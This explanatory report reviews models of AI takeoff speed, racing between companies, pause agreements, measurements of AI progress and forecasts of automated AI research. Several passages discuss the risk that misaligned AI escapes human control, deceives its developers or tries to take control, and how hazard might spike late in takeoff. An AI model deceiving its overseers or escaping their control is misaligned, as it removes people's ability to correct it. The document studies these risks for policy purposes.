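*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same takeoff to study three companies competing for commercial leadership. A company that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner and improves its odds of leading the market, but it also raises the danger for its rivals and ignores their losses. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least 0.083. Three companies choosing one common speed to maximise their joint value would accept a month that lowers H by as little as 0.0025.

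If companies race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that cuts the share of computing power going to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, close to a halt, stretches takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 6 percent. The risk falls to about 4 percent if every company also raises the share going to safety research from 5 to 25 percent. Takeoff still finishes under the rule because computing power keeps doubling.

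Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that racing companies would take 18 months, the AI Futures Project's figure. The result therefore can't be used to confirm that real companies would race at that speed. The calculation also leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies.

Most of the benefit requires a long delay. If rivals abroad limit the delay to a year, all three approaches in this model give a 30-month takeoff, but the risk is 47 percent with the best common speed, 16 percent with minimum shares and 2 percent with learning first. The last two have lower risks because they put far more computing power into safety research.

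A single company achieves much less by slowing to the common speed alone. The others cut the share of computing power they put into capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. Publishing every finding immediately would slow all three companies to the common speed, since none could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication would be delayed and would also help foreign rivals.

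If safety research were a quarter more productive, the competing companies would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the safety gain. The risk would fall from 75 to 66 percent. If their speed stayed the same, it would fall to 63 percent.

### How much the results depend on the inputs

The 75 percent figure is at the high end of expert opinion. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan also tries 25 percent, the chance the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

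If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk. In that case, learning first requires safety research to be only 0.59 times as productive as in the example, but it deprives customers of 43 percent of five years of service, because they get nothing for four years.

A shorter takeoff weakens the case for slowing. When the same 75 percent risk is concentrated in nine months, each month at a given level is more dangerous. At racing speed, the knowledge gained in an extra month is worth about the same as before, but the added exposure rises from 0.026 to 0.064, so the net value of the month falls from about 0.083 to 0.046. When takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, Gan cannot make the model produce a race at the assumed speed, because companies would do better by going even faster or by slowing almost to a stop.

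### The White House accord

Gan applies the racing model to the voluntary accord of September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much from racing as before. Under the model, there is therefore no reason to expect the accord to slow the race.

The accord's audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. If they raised every company's share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. This substantial gain depends on the audits having a large effect, which can't be tested in the model because it doesn't represent auditing.

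### A much longer slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes far beyond a year of delay. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited data centres.

Plan A puts its five-year pause at the end of takeoff, where a pause has no value in Gan's main case. The pause makes sense if danger continues beyond that point and five years of work with expert-level systems would make the step to superintelligence safer.

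Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* tests whether two countries would keep such an agreement. Each must be able to detect a secret restart by the other and respond before the other gains a decisive lead. Because growing computing power speeds up a secret restart, deterring one takes more and more monitoring. The agreement is sustainable only while monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. In an example with assumed costs and benefits, the agreement is sustainable for just under 19 months. It is sustainable for about 25 months if both countries also commit to verified safety research, and for about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile.

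All of these fall well short of five years. The limit comes from growing computing power, so an agreement that also stopped the two countries from adding chips would remove this pressure. Gan's example shows that a five-year pause needs much cheaper monitoring, limits on chips, or a much greater shared fear of catastrophe than in the example, but it doesn't show that Plan A would fail.

### What the models leave out

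Every result here depends on the percentage by which a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and no one has measured it. Amodei thinks safety researchers now get much more done because they have better AI models to work with, but even if he is right, that percentage is still unknown.

Gan also assumes that each month of safety research at the usual level removes the same percentage of later hazard. Real research might produce nothing for years and then solve the problem, or reduce small failures while leaving a fatal flaw untouched. If half of the early knowledge stops working as AI advances, learning first no longer achieves the two results Gan promises, even at the productivity the 40 percent example implies. Bostrom assumes diminishing returns instead, but his rates of progress are also assumptions.

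In Gan's calculations, companies obey the rules, assessors know the true hazard, and inspectors can tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project itself considers that last distinction hard to draw. A company could relabel its ordinary research as safety work and appear to follow a learning phase while continuing to race.

Gan also counts only the risk that misaligned AI escapes human control. Misuse and the gradual handover of power to AI would add risk with each extra month, and a common rule that lasts 69 months gives them almost four times as long to cause harm as an 18-month race. Safety research that prevents an AI from deceiving its developers would do little to keep companies and governments dependent on people. If those risks are large, the safest takeoff is shorter than Gan's figures suggest, or it needs protections that these models don't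 include.

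## How fast AI is advancing and which hazard profile that suggests

Gan and Bostrom had to assume how quickly AI would improve during takeoff. Researchers can check such assumptions only indirectly, because most measurements so far come from before any takeoff. They can still ask whether AI progress is speeding up and, if so, whether AI is the cause.

### Task time horizons

METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent.

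According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This does not mean that it works for that long, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

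Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the tasks used to measure them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger task set and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, down from 165 with the old set. At the new rate, the horizon grows about 6.9-fold in a year, compared with 4.6-fold at the old one. The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. Counting only models since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days, which would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year.

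In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' 50 percent time horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). At a doubling time of 131 days, 20 percent is about six weeks of progress, so the trend still holds. A bigger problem is that the best models now succeed at most of the tasks, which makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in May, so these measurements can't show whether growth sped up later in 2026.

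METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its human testers also start without background knowledge of the project, so they probably take longer than a professional who already knows it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these differences make the chart badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares it with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handled much shorter tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This trend covers only a few months at one company, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic,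 which had not published equally detailed figures. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work.

### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. It had earlier found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

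AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and was fairly steady afterwards. IFP, an American policy think tank, noted in August 2026 that Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend.

Combining many tests makes the index less vulnerable to any one of them becoming too easy, which often happens within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. But nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 matters as much in practice as the step from 140 to 150, so a steady rise in points could hide an accelerating effect on the world.

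### AI doing AI research

The most detailed figures on automated research come from Anthropic, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents them alongside other evidence. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research work that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August.

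Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 percent. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the company works, because AI may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work first. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company did not yet have an AI that could develop its own successor, and that such a system was not inevitable.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work differ widely. Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own speed-up. In a 2025 experiment, AI slowed down experienced programmers who believed it had made them faster.

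METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the closest look by outsiders so far at how fast AI is advancing. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, the company was advancing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a multiplicative scale, AI alone would then account for a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

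Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The finding doesn't contradict Epoch's, because it concerns one company and Epoch's index may not yet have included the models that the faster research produced.

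Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, according to the personal blog post *2027*. Executives raising money for AI have a reason to make such claims.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A company could double its research speed with AI and still be far from an intelligence explosion, because its progress would still depend partly on hiring more people and buying more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, and most of the others are academic economists.

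In their basic model, better AI adds to research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows faster. The term e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. The term c is the number of index points gained per unit of growth in log efficiency.

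Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the past relation between training compute and index scores. The threshold for e is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

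To estimate the actual gain, they take the staff's claim of a fourfold speed-up at face value and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That gives about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the true figure is lower because fourfold is too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, since each recent generation of AI has helped researchers more than the last.

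The result is sensitive to r. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. With r at 1.9, the threshold drops to about 8 percent, and a 9 percent gain would exceed it. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4 percent a point, which is below the threshold either way. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would make r smaller and the threshold higher.

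In a note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half, which is a single doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect agents to be best at parts of the work where testing an idea takes little computing power, such as finding better ways to prompt a model. The early stage of training is harder to improve, because it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at full scale.

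Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. That would delay large effects on output, but not necessarily the danger, because success at hacking is also easy to check.

### A gradual rise with a steep end

Years of steady progress could still lead to a very fast final phase. If AI did a growing share of AI research almost instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would run twice as fast once AI did half the work, five times as fast at 80 percent, and ten times as fast at 90 percent. If AI's share grew from zero by ten percentage points every six months, the pace would only double in the first two and a half years, then increase fivefold in the next two. These figures are upper limits, because AI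 also needs time and chips.

Once AI does all of the research, recursive self-improvement could drive further progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about 18 months of full automation.

The simplest curve with this property is

pace = 1/(1 − 0.05t)

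where t is the number of months since full automation and today's pace is 1. The pace doubles after 10 months and reaches ten times today's after 18. It reaches 100 times less than two months later, and becomes infinite at month 20.

No real process could follow that curve to its end. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in this way unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, keep that time from shrinking so far, though developers might improve one model repeatedly without starting again. Chan and colleagues also consider whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, which would make a software-driven explosion impossible. The evidence on this is mixed.

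A takeoff can outpace governments even if AI's ability never approaches infinity. If each generation takes three months and doubles AI's ability, that ability grows 16-fold in a year.

If progress has these two stages, the hazard rate is likely to stay low for a long time and then rise sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.2 percent a month for three years of gradual progress and 5 percent a month for a final six months of rapid progress. The cumulative hazard is 0.072 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second, so the total risk is about 31 percent, and about four-fifths of the hazard falls in the last six months.

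During the plateau, people use weaker systems and see them fail, as they did in the break-ins of 2026. The usual account of a fast takeoff leaves out this period. Those lessons might come too slowly to help during the spike, which the usual account of a gradual takeoff leaves out. A forecaster who relied on the three safe years would estimate the risk over the next six months at about 1.2 percent, but in this example it is 26 percent. Gan's model has a similar shape, but only because Gan assumed it.

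How people classify such a takeoff depends on when they think it begins. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder milestone, so it would count most of the plateau as part of the timeline before takeoff. Someone who measures from the first broadly useful agents would call the same history a gradual takeoff with a fast ending.

Christiano long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Someone can expect years of visible progress and still expect it to end badly.

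A steep rise in capability would raise some dangers more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to make a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. The spike in risk would therefore be worst where protection depends on slow physical work, or where people need to notice that an AI is deceiving them. If growth comes in spurts, there could be several smaller spikes with quieter periods between them.

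The evidence from late 2026 fits the first stage better than the second. Epoch's trend is steady, and the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself. A second stage is a risk because the feedback is getting stronger, and the most alarming sign of that comes from a single company whose evidence is largely secret.

### Forecasts side by side

Forecasts of when the steep phase might begin have changed a lot in a year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. By April, the group was moving its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) reported that the forecaster Eli Lifland had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030.

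Kokotajlo's own shift came partly from lowering his estimate of how good an Automated Coder has to be. He had thought it would need to do tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

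In July, Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. After METR's November report, all of the group's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

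In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the chance of this in 2027 is somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting to a single report. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Others expect the steep phase later or doubt that there will be one. In METR's simple model, AI automates over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP notes that if research becomes harder as fast as AI adds effort, even full automation might only keep the current trend going. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before most of the evidence about automated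 research existed.

| Forecast | When research is automated | How fast progress could be afterwards | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman researcher probably in 2027 | About 18 months from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, in the group's worked example | METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is right, and nobody deliberately slows down |
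| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50 percent for 2027 | Much faster than in previous years | Small changes in acceleration can shift the date a lot |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Months-long research projects by mid 2028, by a tentative extrapolation | Ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation | Returns to research stay above 1 and no bottleneck appears |
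| METR's simple model, 2026 | Over 99 percent of tasks by 2032 | Not forecast | Recent trends continue |
| Naam, November 2026 | Later than forecasts based on METR's chart | Not forecast | Slower progress on real work at OpenAI and Google continues |
| IFP, August 2026 | No date of its own | Possibly no faster than today | Harder research or lack of data cancels the gain |

The rows describe different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. For example, an AI that can finish most months-long projects might still need people to choose the projects, and so fall short of a superhuman researcher. The forecasts also provide little information about how long takeoff would last, which has received much less attention than when it would start. The 18 months in the first row is only an illustration, and the 18 months in the third row measures a change in pace, not the arrival of any particular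 ability.

### From capability to hazard

To estimate a hazard rate from these trends, a forecaster also needs the chance that an AI would try to take control and the chance that people would stop it. If the number of systems able to do serious damage doubled in a year while the chance that each one tried fell to a quarter of its earlier value, the hazard from them would roughly halve. METR's horizons and Epoch's index would not reflect that drop, or a rise in hazard if systems became harder to control.

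Smooth progress so far is also weak evidence that it will stay smooth, because the first months of an intelligence explosion could look like ordinary variation between models. On the illustrative curve above, the pace two months after full automation is only 11 percent higher than at the start. That would raise the gain on Epoch's index from 14 points a year to about 15.6, which is within the range that different start dates already give.

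In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted its time-horizon data much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The data cover models from 2019 to early 2025, when AI did little of the research that produced its successors, so the trend cannot rule out a later feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

The public may also notice the change late, because companies use new systems internally first and METR does not measure every model they release. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated their research and how quickly their algorithms are improving.

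Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest randomised trials that vary research teams' labour, computing power or access to more capable AI. Such data could show whether the product r × e × c is approaching 1 before the acceleration becomes obvious in test scores. Estimating the hazard would require separate evidence about how the resulting systems behave when they have a chance to escape control.
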